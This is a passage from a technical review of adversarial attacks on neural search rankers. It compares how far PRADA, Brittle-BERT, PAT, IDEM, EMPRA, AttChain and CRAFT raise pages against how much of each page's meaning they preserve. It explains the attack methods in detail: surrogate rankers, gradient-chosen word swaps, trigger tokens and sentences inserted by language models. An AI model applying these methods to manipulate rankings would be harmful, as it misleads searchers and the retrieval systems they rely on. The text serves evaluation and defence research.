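Here d′ᵢ is the i-th of the n sentences in the edited page. TT is a model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the original supports that sentence. The bracket counts 1 if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so RF is the share of edited sentences that pass. The final measure is

OrigFaith = RF(d′, d) / RF(d, d).

The division is necessary because the model sometimes rejects a page's own sentences. Suppose a page has four sentences, and the model accepts only three when comparing the page with itself, for a score of 0.75. An attacker then adds a sentence that the page does not support. Three of the five sentences pass, for a raw score of 0.6, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.8. A model that accepted all four original sentences would also have given 0.8, so the division corrects the error in this case. But it can also inflate the score. If the attacker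 instead deleted the one sentence that the model wrongly rejects, OrigFaith would be 1/0.75, or 1.33, which is higher than the untouched page's score of 1.

The formula misses deletions even when the model makes no mistakes. A page that loses half its sentences still scores 1, because everything left on it follows from the original. Computing RF(d, d′), which checks the original's sentences against the edited page, would reveal the loss. Bardas and colleagues average both directions in another measure, which checks for invented facts by comparing the edited page with ten similar documents in the collection. A page could still score well on that measure after dropping its original message.

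OrigFaith also gives every unsupported sentence the same weight. A harmless remark about cactus flowers and a false statement about the delivery charge would each count as one failure. On a two-sentence page, such as the cactus shop's, the raw score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The scores depend on TrueTeacher, the model behind TT. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, trained it to detect summaries that are inconsistent with their source. They generated summaries of news articles with models of various sizes, had a much larger language model label about 1.4 million of them, and trained on these labels and an existing entailment dataset. The model's average ROC-AUC on five test sets was 87.8, ranging from 78.1 to 93.6. Given one consistent and one inconsistent summary, it therefore scores the consistent one higher about 88% of the time on average. Some of its judgments about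 individual sentences will be wrong, and edited web pages differ from the news summaries it was trained on.

### Asking people

Researchers usually test automatic measures against human judgement, but human ratings depend on the scale. Wu and colleagues used a consistency scale from 0 to 2. A 2 means that the edited page is completely consistent with the original, a 1 that it is partially relevant and a reader can still understand the original information, and a 0 that it is not relevant. A page that stays on its subject but reverses its main claim is hard to place on this scale.

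Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how well meaning is preserved in attacks on machine translation. A score of 0 means that the meaning is completely different or the sentence is meaningless, 1 that the topic is the same but the meaning is different, 2 that some key information differs, and 3 that only details differ. Scores of 4 and 5 both mean that the meaning is essentially the same, but a 5 also requires natural wording, so the top of the scale measures fluency as well as fidelity.

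Annotators also disagree. Wu and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means the annotators agreed perfectly, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict. Kappa for the consistency grades was 0.41 on pages that PRADA had edited and 0.30 on pages stuffed with query words. Wu and colleagues call values above 0.4 moderate agreement, so an average grade from three annotators is also a rough figure.

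Michel and colleagues checked how closely three easily computed measures of text overlap follow human ratings, using 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences. The best was chrF, which compares short strings of characters and had a correlation of 0.59. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, had a correlation of 0.42. Part of chrF's advantage probably comes from misspellings, one of the three kinds of attack in the sample, because a word with two letters swapped counts as a different word in a word-based measure.

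### Twenty added tokens

A worked example shows how far the measures can diverge on a single edit. Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token sentence to a 58-token passage and leaves everything else alone. Suppose also that each original token finds a match of 0.97 in the edited passage, slightly below 1 because its context has changed, and that each added token finds a match of 0.5 in the original. These values are illustrative. BERTScore then gives

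R = 0.97,

P = (58 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.5) / 78 ≈ 0.85,

F1 = (2 × 0.85 × 0.97) / (0.85 + 0.97) ≈ 0.91.

If the attacker adds the same sentence to a 400-token page, which is short enough to avoid the 510-token cut-off, precision rises to (400 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.5) / 420 ≈ 0.95, and F1 rises to 0.96.

The other measures need more assumptions. For OrigFaith, we assume that the passage has four sentences and the longer page has 28, and that the model accepts all of these sentences but rejects the addition. For USE similarity, we treat the edited page's embedding as a length-weighted average of the embeddings of the old and new text, with a cosine of 0.3 between the two. This is only a rough approximation of the real encoder.

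| Measure | 58-token passage | 400-token page |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted tokens | 20 | 20 |
| Token edit distance | 20 | 20 |
| Edit distance divided by original length | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| USE similarity (rough) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| OrigFaith | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The scores range from 0.80 to 1.00 on the short passage. On the longer page, every score that takes length into account improves, and USE similarity rounds to 1. So a threshold that limits an attacker on short passages may allow almost any added sentence on long pages.

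The match of 0.5 for added tokens is also low for some models. If unrelated text typically matches at 0.83, as the documentation's example implies, the short passage's F1 would be 0.95 before rescaling and about 0.7 after.

### Two meanings of "semantic similarity"

Three of the main studies report a score called "semantic similarity" or "similarity score", abbreviated SS, but they do not all compute the same thing. PRADA's SS is USE similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. Karmakar and colleagues also use USE similarity, but with a later release of the encoder and a scale of 0 to 1. Bigdeli and colleagues describe their fidelity measures as consistent with PRADA's, but their SS is BERTScore F1.

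CRAFT's scores therefore cannot be compared with those from the other two studies. In the worked example, the same insertion scores 0.91 on BERTScore F1 and roughly 0.96 on USE similarity. A reader who mistook these for the same measure would wrongly conclude that they came from two attacks, one of which preserved more of the page.

PRADA's SS differs in each study. On MS MARCO passages, Wu and colleagues report 93.2. Karmakar and colleagues report between 0.85 and 0.89, but their version of the attack also changed a larger share of the text in most tests, so the encoder is not the only difference. Bigdeli and colleagues report mostly 0.9, but they round to one decimal place in their main comparison, so the value could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95. If unrelated texts score 0.83, that range covers more than half the distance between unrelated and identical texts.

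### Which measure suits which edit

Substitutions and insertions change a page in different ways, and a measure that works for one can be blind to the other.

| Measure | What it detects | What it ignores | Edits it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | How much of the wording the attacker altered | Whether the new words mean the same | Word substitution |
| Inserted tokens | Amount of added text | Substitutions, deletions and meaning | Added words or sentences |
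| Token edit distance | Insertions, deletions and substitutions | Meaning; also page length, unless divided by it | Any edit, as a measure of its size |
| ROUGE-L recall | Loss or reordering of original words | All added text; synonyms | Deletion and rewriting |
| USE similarity, whole document | Broad changes of subject or vocabulary | Most word order; small edits to long pages | Substitution and rewriting of short texts |
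| USE similarity, by sentence | Changes within matching sentences | Added sentences, unless the researcher sets a rule for them | Word substitution |
| BERTScore recall | Loss of original content, allowing for synonyms | Most added text | Deletion and rewriting |
| BERTScore precision | Added content unlike the original | Deleted content; repetition of existing words | Added sentences |
| BERTScore F1 | Loss and addition together | Which of the two occurred; text after the cut-off | Mixed edits to short texts |
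| OrigFaith | Sentences that the original does not support | Deleted sentences; whether a failure is harmless or a contradiction | Added or rewritten sentences |
| Human rating | Changes that matter to a reader, including reversed claims | Distinctions finer than the scale allows | Any edit, in small samples |

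## What do word substitutions gain, and what do they cost?

A word substitution attack keeps a page's sentences but swaps some of their words for near-synonyms. By most similarity measures it is among the more faithful attacks, but also one of the weaker ones. Pages edited this way often rise in the rankings, but seldom far enough for searchers to notice. PRADA is the standard example. In the journal version of the PRADA paper, Wu and colleagues say they chose synonyms because misspelling, deleting, adding or reordering words tends to break the grammar, which a spelling or grammar checker can catch.

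### How PRADA chooses its swaps

PRADA assumes the attacker can see only the target's rankings. The attacker therefore has no gradients and starts by training a surrogate model. Wu and colleagues sent a set of queries to the target ranker, treated the top result for each query as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, and trained a BERT model on these labels. The surrogate ranked passages almost as well as the target, with a mean reciprocal rank (a measure that rewards placing the relevant result near the top) of 0.331 against the target's 0.344.

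The attacker then uses the surrogate to find the influential words in the target document. If s is the surrogate's score and c is any competing document in the list, the loss is

L = Σ max(0, 1 − s(q, d) + s(q, c)).

A competitor adds to the loss unless the target outscores it by at least 1. The importance of a token with embedding eᵢ is

Iᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖²,

the squared length of the gradient, which is large when a small change to that token would change the loss a lot. PRADA takes the 50 most important tokens in a web document, or 20 in a passage, and shifts their embeddings in three steps that reduce the loss. Each shifted embedding is a point that would improve the page's score but usually matches no actual word.

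To get back to words, PRADA looks up each original word in a set of counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms close together and keep antonyms apart. A replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. PRADA picks the candidate nearest to the shifted embedding, makes the swap and submits the query to the real ranker. If the page has risen, the swap stays. Otherwise the old word goes back and the attack moves on to the next token. (The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its prose: it picks the candidate nearest to the original word, which would favour meaning over rank.)

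Under these rules, PRADA could change *moist* to *damp* on the cactus shop's page, but it could not add *cactus*, because *cactus* is not a synonym of any word there.

### Which steps protect the meaning

The synonym list, the cap on altered tokens and the final check against the real ranker all help preserve the document's meaning. The final check is meant to improve the ranking, but it also undoes every swap that didn't improve it. The surrogate, the importance scores and the shifted embeddings serve only to improve the ranking. The problem definition includes a threshold on whole-document similarity, but the pseudocode never checks it.

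Wu and colleagues removed parts of the attack to find out what each contributed:

| Version of PRADA | Success, documents | USE similarity, documents | Success, passages | USE similarity, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 0.952 | 91.4% | 0.932 |
| Random words instead of influential ones | 86.1% | 0.948 | 87.1% | 0.927 |
| Random shifts of the embeddings | 94.7% | 0.946 | 90.2% | 0.926 |
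| No synonym list and no rank check | 39.6% | 0.925 | 47.8% | 0.826 |
| Random shifts, no synonym list and no rank check | 5.8% | 0.923 | 10.6% | 0.824 |

The gradients matter less than one might expect. Shifting the embeddings at random lowers the success rate by at most two percentage points, and choosing the words at random still leaves it above 86%. Removing the last step lowers both success and similarity far more. This removes both the synonym list and the rank check, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but losing the synonym list probably explains most of the drop in similarity, and losing the rank check most of the drop in success.

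PRADA may work largely by trial and error, which matters when interpreting its success rate. The attacker tries up to 50 word swaps on the real ranker and keeps the ones that help. The attack counts as a success if even one swap raises the page by one position, and the page can never end up lower than it started.

### PRADA against repeated query terms

Wu and colleagues' 2022 experiment used 200 queries per collection. For each query, they attacked nine documents, one from each block of ten positions between 11 and 100. They compared PRADA with an old spamming trick, which picks a random place in the text and replaces the next 50 words (20 in a passage) with query words. The trick needs neither a surrogate nor access to the ranker.

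| Attack | Texts | Success rate | Words changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Documents | 96.7% | 4.0% | 0.952 |
| Repeated query terms | Documents | 93.1% | 12.8% | 0.879 |
| PRADA | Passages | 91.4% | 7.8% | 0.932 |
| Repeated query terms | Passages | 99.5% | 24.0% | 0.856 |

On long documents, PRADA was better on every measure. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports a 3.9% lead over spamming, but this is a relative figure, equal to 3.6 percentage points. On passages, repetition was ahead by 8.1 points, but its similarity was 0.076 lower.

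The similarity comparison is a little unfair to repetition, which always used its whole allowance of words, while PRADA used less than a third. Wu and colleagues varied the allowance from 10 to 60 words on long documents, and PRADA had the higher success rate throughout. They did not report the same test on passages, where a few repeated words might have been enough.

In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) put the query once at the front of passages ranked between 51 and 100. Every passage rose, by an average of 70.3 positions out of a possible 74.5 or so. PRADA, which substitutes words, gained 23.2 positions on the same passages. Adding the query also leaves every original word in place, so the argument for PRADA has to rest on concealment as well as on keeping content, since a pasted query is easy to spot.

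Wu and colleagues do not report an average rank gain, but they give one worked example, a page about Japan's system of government. PRADA moved it from position 60 to 35, and repetition moved it to 38. Some of PRADA's swaps were harmless, such as *helpful* for *useful*. Another replaced *it* with *he* in a sentence about the constitution, which left the sentence without a clear subject.

### Why short texts are harder to edit faithfully

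Wu and colleagues suggest that a passage has fewer influential words and that substitutions become less reasonable in very short texts. Judging by their figures, another, simpler reason is that each word makes up more of the text.

Methods that used the full allowance changed 13.0% of the words in a document and 24.5% in a passage. On that basis, PRADA's 4.0% and 7.8% correspond to about 15 and 6 words. Changing 15 words lowered a document's similarity by 0.048, or about 0.003 per word. Changing 6 words lowered a passage's similarity by 0.068, or about 0.011 per word, more than three times as much. Per percentage point of text changed, however, passages lost slightly less similarity than documents. Text length therefore seems enough to explain the per-word difference, without assuming that PRADA found worse synonyms for passages.

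A bad synonym also does more harm in a short text, because a reader is less likely to miss it than in a document of a thousand words. Chen and colleagues give two examples of PRADA's changes to a four-sentence passage, about 50 words long, that advises parents to carry their baby in a sling. In one version, the passage rose from position 88 to 27, but *bond* became *bondage*. In another, made with a poorer surrogate, it reached only position 65, and *sling* became *slingshot*.

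The cruder attack, repeating query words, works better on short texts. In the journal version, Wu and colleagues found that query words made up about 24% of the average passage after repetition. They think each added query word raises the score a lot because neural rankers still respond strongly to exact matches.

### One word instead of many

Karmakar and colleagues asked in January 2026 how far a page can rise if the attacker changes a single word. They chose the new word with a method they call the query center. It averages the counter-fitted embeddings of the query's words, the same kind of embeddings PRADA uses, and takes the vocabulary word nearest that average. For a query about watering a cactus, the result might be *water* or *plant*.

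They tried three ways of placing this word. One inserts it at the start of the passage, and another substitutes it for the most similar word already there. The third, which was the most effective, ranks the positions by the ranker's gradients, tries the word at each of the top 20 and keeps the insertion that raises the score most. The best variant is therefore a one-word insertion, although the paper compares it with PRADA's substitutions.

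| Ranker and queries | Attack | Success rate | Tokens changed | USE similarity | Average rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TREC 2019 | PRADA | 96.7% | 12.3% | 0.87 | 17.8 |
| BERT, TREC 2019 | One word | 91.0% | 1.5% | 0.97 | 13.0 |
| BERT, TREC 2020 | PRADA | 97.7% | 13.8% | 0.85 | 20.1 |
| BERT, TREC 2020 | One word | 87.1% | 1.5% | 0.97 | 9.5 |
| monoT5, TREC 2019 | PRADA | 69.8% | 9.7% | 0.89 | 11.6 |
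| monoT5, TREC 2019 | One word | 65.2% | 1.2% | 0.97 | 11.8 |
| monoT5, TREC 2020 | PRADA | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| monoT5, TREC 2020 | One word | 59.5% | 1.1% | 0.96 | 8.0 |

On BERT, PRADA gained more positions than the one-word attack but had lower similarity. On the 2019 queries, it gained 4.9 more positions and its similarity was 0.10 lower. On the 2020 queries, it gained more than twice as many positions and its similarity was 0.12 lower.

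On monoT5, the ranker based on T5, PRADA's extra changes added almost nothing. The one-word attack had the larger average gain on both sets of queries and kept more of the original text, so PRADA is off the trade-off frontier if gain is measured in positions. PRADA stays on the frontier if gain is measured by success rate, but its lead on the 2020 queries is only a tenth of a percentage point. One of PRADA's entries also looks doubtful, because changing 3.6% of the tokens lowered similarity to 0.88, while changing 9.7% lowered it only to 0.89.

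A single word, the query center, is probably so efficient because it comes from the query itself. PRADA's replacements are synonyms of words on the page, and they help only if one of them happens to suit the query better. Even the simplest query-center variant, which puts the word at the front and needs no access to the ranker's internals, gained 9.2 positions on monoT5 with the 2019 queries, compared with 11.6 for PRADA with full access.

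The variant that actually substitutes a word was the weakest. With the 2019 queries, it raised 53.8% of the targets on monoT5 and 38.1% on BERT, with average gains of 7.5 and 4.6 positions. Its similarity was 0.98 in every test, slightly above that of the best variant, so there is still a trade-off between fidelity and gain when only one word changes.

Karmakar and colleagues ran PRADA with white-box access to avoid the computation a surrogate model requires. This makes the comparison with their best variant fairer, but the results show how little change a ranker can tolerate, not what an outsider without that access could do to a public search engine. The test sets are also small, at 43 and 54 queries.

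### Which pages move most easily

Pages in the middle of the first hundred results are the easiest to raise. On long documents, Wu and colleagues raised 84.5% of the targets that started at positions 11 to 20 and 87.5% of those at 91 to 100. If these figures come from the same attacks as the overall rate of 96.7%, the seven blocks of ten positions in between must average 99.8%. Karmakar and colleagues found a similar pattern with one-word edits and call roughly positions 40 to 80 the "Goldilocks zone".

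They suggest that pages near the top already have relevance scores close to the maximum, while pages near the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. The way researchers count success may add to the effect. A page at position 11 has to overtake one of ten high-scoring pages. A page in the middle probably has neighbours with nearly the same score, so a tiny improvement is enough to pass one of them.

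The pattern is less reliable further down the list. Chen and colleagues also ran PRADA on the last five of 1,000 results, and 68.0% of these rose, compared with 77.9% of those that started between ranks 51 and 100. But when Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, the bottom results rose more often, 74.3% against 59.8%.

Pages can gain many positions and still rank low. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the bottom pages gained 65.2 positions on average, nearly three times as many as the mid-ranked ones, yet only one in a thousand reached the top 50. Of the mid-ranked pages, 3.5% reached the top ten. Bigdeli and colleagues put that figure at 1.2%. Karmakar and colleagues argue that smaller rises can still matter, because a search system with several ranking stages discards many candidates between stages. A page that climbs from 60 to 45 would reach the next stage if the system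 kept only the top 50.

### Why PRADA's figures differ between papers

PRADA's success rate on MS MARCO passages ranges from 25% to 97%, depending on who ran it and how:

| Test | Ranker | How the attacker guided the edits | Success rate | Average rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | BERT | Surrogate | 91.4% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | BERT | White-box access | 94.4% | Not reported |
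| Karmakar and colleagues, TREC 2019 | BERT | White-box access | 96.7% | 17.8 |
| Karmakar and colleagues, TREC 2019 | monoT5 | White-box access | 69.8% | 11.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | MiniLM | Surrogate trained on 6,837 queries | 77.9% | 23.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | MiniLM | Surrogate trained on 200 queries | 69.6% | 17.4 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | MiniLM | Surrogate | 59.8% | 13.4 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | RankZephyr | Edits transferred from the MiniLM test | 25.4% | −1.6 |

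The rows for Chen and for Bigdeli cover pages that MiniLM, a smaller relative of BERT, initially ranked between 51 and 100. Wu and colleagues attacked pages that started between positions 11 and 100, and Karmakar and colleagues worked with lists of 100 results.

Access to the ranker explains some of the variation. When Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate with the target ranker, success on passages rose by 3 percentage points, but the share of words changed rose from 7.8% to 10.2% and similarity fell from 0.932 to 0.920. They think that more accurate gradients let more swaps pass the rank check. PRADA keeps every swap that passes, even after the page reaches a satisfactory position, so an attacker who knows more about the ranker gains rank but preserves less of the page's content. White-box access therefore probably lowered PRADA's similarity in the tests by Karmakar and colleagues too,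 but a drop of 0.012 is only a small part of the gap between 0.932 and their 0.87.

Chen and colleagues remark that a weaker ranker is easier to attack. They came close to the original success rates on some samples, particularly when the ranker was poor. Wu and colleagues' results on two older neural rankers, Conv-KNRM and Duet, fit this pattern. PRADA succeeded on about 96% of long documents with each, as it did on BERT, but needed to change only about 3% of the words.

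The surrogate in those two tests was still a BERT model, quite unlike the rankers under attack. Wu and colleagues attribute the high success partly to the last step, in which the attacker checks each swap against the actual target. Without that check, the results are much worse. *EMPRA* reports the same 77.9% success rate on MiniLM as Chen and colleagues, but only 59.9% and 62.9% when the edited passages were submitted to two rankers that the surrogate was not trained to imitate. On RankZephyr, a ranker built on a large language model, only a quarter of the passages rose, and the average passage fell 1.6 positions.

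Bigdeli and colleagues may have got lower figures than Chen and colleagues on the same MiniLM ranker because of the queries they used. They started with 1,000 queries and generated training examples for their own attack, CRAFT. For 125 of the queries, no example raised a page far enough to meet their standard. All 125 went into the 200-query test set, so these difficult queries make up 62.5% of it, compared with 12.5% of the original sample. On the TREC 2019 queries, which they did not filter in this way, PRADA's success rate was 73.1% and its average gain was 19.7 positions.

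## What do added or rewritten sentences gain, and what do they cost?

Word substitution only replaces words with near-synonyms, so it cannot introduce a subject the page never mentions. Most attacks that add or rewrite text raise a page much further. In a comparison from May 2026, adding one sentence of 12 to 30 tokens raised mid-ranked pages by 49 to 60 positions on average, roughly four times PRADA's gain on the same pages. Rewriting changed the text most but raised pages slightly less than adding a sentence did.

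### Short trigger phrases

A trigger is a short string of words that an attacker adds to a page, usually at the start, to raise the ranker's score. The attacker leaves the original text unchanged.

Brittle-BERT, from Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, makes no attempt to keep the trigger readable. It requires white-box access. The attack puts a few placeholder tokens at the start of the page and estimates how the score would change if a given word replaced one of them:

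change in score ≈ (e_v − e_x) · ∇Φ.

Here e_x is the embedding of the current token, e_v is the embedding of the candidate word, and ∇Φ is the gradient of the ranker's score at the current token. The estimate lets the attack compare every word in the vocabulary without running the ranker on each one. The attack keeps the most promising combinations and repeats the search until the score stops improving. The edit can use at most 20 tokens and has no other limit.

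Wang and colleagues accepted that such triggers look unnatural, because they also wanted to learn which words affect the ranker. An average of three tokens was enough to move a short passage from below position 50 into the top three. About half of the chosen tokens were query words. Others, such as *tornadoes*, recurred across many queries, so a passage can rise because of a word unrelated to its subject.

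PAT, the attack in *Order-Disorder* (2022), searches for a trigger that raises a surrogate's score. According to Chen and colleagues, the search also has to satisfy constraints on fluency and meaning. With the best surrogate and at most 12 added tokens, PAT raised mid-ranked passages by 41.9 positions and Brittle-BERT raised them by 67.3. The average perplexity was 50.9 for PAT's passages and 107.9 for Brittle-BERT's, compared with 37.3 for the originals. PAT's constraints probably explain much of the difference between the two attacks' results.

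PAT also depends on a good surrogate. Its average gain fell to 12.5 positions with a surrogate trained on only 200 queries and to 2.0 with one trained on a different dataset. For the baby-sling page in the previous section, the best surrogate produced a trigger that raised it from position 88 to 2, while the surrogate trained on the different dataset produced one that lowered it to 107.

### Added sentences

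IDEM, the attack that Chen and colleagues propose, adds a complete sentence. A language model called BART fills a gap between the query and the page, so its sentence tends to relate to both. The ranker has no influence on what BART writes. The attack generates up to 500 sentences of at most 12 words, tries each one at every sentence boundary and selects the version with the highest score:

score = α · coherence + (1 − α) · relevance.

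The relevance score comes from a surrogate, and the coherence score comes from BERT's next-sentence prediction, which estimates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. Both scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues set α, the weight on coherence, to 0.5 for mid-ranked pages and only 0.1 for pages at the bottom of the list. The share of pages reaching the top ten began to fall at these values, so harder targets allow less weight on coherence. The success rate was much less sensitive to α and hardly changed up to 0.95. Even a high α protects only the flow of the text, because next-sentence prediction doesn't check whether the new sentence agrees with the page.

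EMPRA builds its new sentence from one already on the page. It moves the sentence's embedding in small steps towards the query, the top-ranked page or a similar sentence from that page, then converts the result back into words. It keeps the original sentence and inserts the new one where a weighted score like IDEM's is highest. The pseudocode in *EMPRA* doesn't include a check for the minimum similarity in the problem definition, so preserving the meaning depends on the small steps and the coherence score.

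CRAFT, from Bigdeli and colleagues, trains a language model to write the added sentence. To create training examples, the researchers gave another model the query, the target page and the five top-ranked pages. They inserted its suggestions at different points in the page and used the target ranker to find the page's new position. If no suggestion moved the page into the top ten, the model revised the best ones, for up to five rounds. The researchers then trained two models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, on the most successful examples.

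In the last stage of training, each model learned to prefer sentences that reached the top ten over sentences that narrowly missed. For the Llama version, this raised the average gain on mid-ranked MS MARCO passages from 47.1 to 59.7 positions. The reward at this stage depends only on rank, so some of the improvement may have come from sacrificing fidelity. Bigdeli and colleagues compare the models before and after this stage only on measures of rank.

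### Step-by-step rewriting

In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe AttChain, which uses a language model to edit the target page over five rounds. In each round, the attack samples 20 higher-ranked pages, favouring those nearest the top, and the model picks five to imitate. For each of the five, the model writes a new version of the target page, working in key words and phrases from the higher-ranked page. The version that rises most in the ranking goes into the next round, regardless of how similar it is to the original.

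The main protection for the original text is a budget of 25 words, which the attack allocates by the formula

words to change = 25 × (current position − position of the imitated page) / starting position.

Liu and colleagues intend this to keep the whole attack within the budget, but it doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a page starts at position 100 and imitates the page at position 4. The first allowance is 24 words. If the page only reaches position 44, the next allowance for imitating the same page is 10 words, for a total of 34. This may partly explain why Bigdeli and colleagues measured an average edit distance of 38.8 tokens for AttChain. A language model may also change more words than it was told to, and a word can consist of several tokens.

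Liu and colleagues found that AttChain beat IDEM on long web documents. For pages at the bottom of a list of 100, they report average gains of 91.2 positions for AttChain and 69.6 for IDEM. The AttChain figure is slightly too high to fit their report that 39.1% of AttChain's pages reached the top ten. Even if all of those pages had reached first place and all the others had stopped at position 11, the average gain would have been 90.9. AttChain may still be the stronger attack on long documents, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

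In one example, AttChain moved a page from position 98 to 2 but changed its claims. The query asks about medication for tension headaches, and the page explains what the location of a headache means. The original page reported that the National Headache Foundation classes headache as a neurobiological disease. AttChain added that the disease "requires specific treatments", which makes the new claim look like the foundation's own. The edited page also gave strain or pressure as a cause of headaches. IDEM left the original sentences unchanged and moved the same page to position 7.

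Rewriting a whole passage at once was less effective than adding one sentence. In *EMPRA*, the researchers asked GPT-4 to raise mid-ranked passages while keeping their content and structure. The passages rose 49.9 positions on average, compared with 70.3 when IDEM added one sentence using a good surrogate model. In the paper's printed example, GPT-4 completely rewrote the passage and moved it from position 91 to 33, while IDEM moved it to position 2.

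The RL-MARA attack, discussed earlier, combines changes to words, phrases and sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code is not public and its paper gave too little detail to reproduce it.

### The CRAFT comparison

Bigdeli and colleagues ran eight attacks on the same MiniLM ranker, counting the two versions of CRAFT separately. They used 200 MS MARCO queries and the 200 queries from each of the two TREC years. For each query, they chose ten target passages from a list of 1,000. The "Easy-5" targets came from positions 51 to 100, one from each block of ten positions, and the "Hard-5" targets were the last five passages, at positions 996 to 1,000. The results for MS MARCO were:

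| Attack | Rank gain, Easy-5 | BERTScore F1, Easy-5 | Edit distance, Easy-5 | Rank gain, Hard-5 | BERTScore F1, Hard-5 | Edit distance, Hard-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 13.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 75.5 | 0.9 | 18.5 |
| Brittle-BERT | 22.6 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 744.5 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| PAT | −3.3 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 79.6 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| IDEM | 49.3 | 0.9 | 11.6 | 780.8 | 0.9 | 22.4 |
| EMPRA | 57.6 | 0.9 | 29.8 | 828.5 | 0.8 | 32.7 |
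| AttChain | 47.9 | 0.8 | 38.8 | 855.2 | 0.7 | 39.0 |
| CRAFT-Qwen | 54.5 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 911.5 | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| CRAFT-Llama | 59.7 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 940.5 | 0.8 | 19.7 |

IDEM's edit distance of 22.4 on the Hard-5 targets is probably a mistake, since it is exactly twice the 11.2 tokens that IDEM inserted.

### The frontier for mid-ranked pages

BERTScore barely separates these attacks on the Easy-5 targets. Seven of the eight scores round to 0.9, and AttChain's rounds to 0.8. Edit distance ignores meaning, but it is precise enough to plot a trade-off frontier between positions gained and tokens changed.

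None of the other methods beats IDEM, CRAFT-Qwen or CRAFT-Llama on both ranking gain and number of changed tokens. CRAFT-Llama gains more than EMPRA with about ten fewer changed tokens. IDEM gains slightly more than AttChain with less than a third of the changes. It also gains more than PRADA with fewer changes, and more than twice as much as Brittle-BERT with the same number. PAT lowered its target pages by an average of 3.3 positions.

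CRAFT-Llama gains 10.4 more positions than IDEM but changes 8.3 more tokens, which is about 1.3 positions per additional token. IDEM's own edits gain more than four positions per token, so the returns diminish quickly. CRAFT-Qwen is on the frontier only because it changes 0.8 fewer tokens than CRAFT-Llama, and it gains 5.2 fewer positions. Like the watering tip in the cactus example, it sits in a dip in the frontier, so a weighted sum of gain and edit distance would never select it.

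The frontier is much the same for the TREC queries. IDEM and CRAFT-Llama are still on it in both years, but CRAFT-Qwen no longer is. In 2020 the frontier also includes PAT, which gained 2.7 positions for 6.3 tokens that year.

Bigdeli and colleagues also ran RankZephyr, the ranker built on a large language model, on the same edited MS MARCO pages, so their fidelity was unchanged. CRAFT-Llama's average gain fell from 59.7 to 37.9 positions and IDEM's from 49.3 to 19.1, but the same three attacks remained on the frontier.

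The comparison comes from the group that built CRAFT and EMPRA, and its treatment of the older attacks may have favoured CRAFT. *EMPRA*, an earlier paper from the same group, tested these attacks on similar targets with two kinds of guidance. One was a surrogate trained on the target ranker's output. The other was a generic ranker trained on different data. Average gains for mid-ranked passages were:

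| Attack | *EMPRA*, good surrogate | *EMPRA*, generic ranker | CRAFT study, TREC 2019 | CRAFT study, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 23.2 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| Brittle-BERT | 67.3 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 22.6 |
| PAT | 41.9 | 2.0 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| IDEM | 70.3 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 49.3 |
| EMPRA | 72.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 57.6 |

The TREC results are all within 2.4 positions of those with the generic ranker. Although the queries differ, this suggests that the CRAFT study also used a generic ranker to guide the older attacks. The MS MARCO results are lower still, probably because most of the queries in that test set are difficult.

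CRAFT had better guidance because it learned from the target ranker's responses. Its published procedure also uses that ranker to choose among the finished sentences, although the researchers say elsewhere in the paper that CRAFT needs no access to the target after training. CRAFT-Llama gained 67.6 positions on the TREC 2019 queries, less than either IDEM or EMPRA gained with a good surrogate in the earlier paper. With equal guidance, the order of the attacks might well change.

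### Why distant pages lose more similarity

Passages that are harder to promote tend to lose more similarity to the original, even when the attack adds no more text. CRAFT-Llama inserted about 20 tokens into both mid-ranked and bottom-ranked MS MARCO passages, but its BERTScore was 0.9 for the mid-ranked passages and 0.8 for the bottom-ranked ones. Across the eight attacks and three sets of queries, the rounded score was lower for the bottom-ranked passages in 13 of the 24 comparisons and the same in the other 11.

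Because of the rounding, the drop may be much smaller than 0.1. Bigdeli and colleagues give two decimal places for CRAFT's training examples, whose scores averaged 0.88 for mid-ranked passages and 0.85 for bottom-ranked ones. Bottom-ranked passages are usually about something other than the query, so a sentence that suits the query has less in common with the rest of the passage. They may also be shorter, which would have a similar effect.

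Bigdeli and colleagues used a language model to classify why CRAFT-Llama had failed to raise 200 passages far enough, 100 from each group. Among the 100 mid-ranked passages, the most common problem, found in 40, was that the new sentence mostly repeated what was already on the page. Such a sentence barely reduces fidelity, but it adds nothing new that would make the ranker place the page higher.

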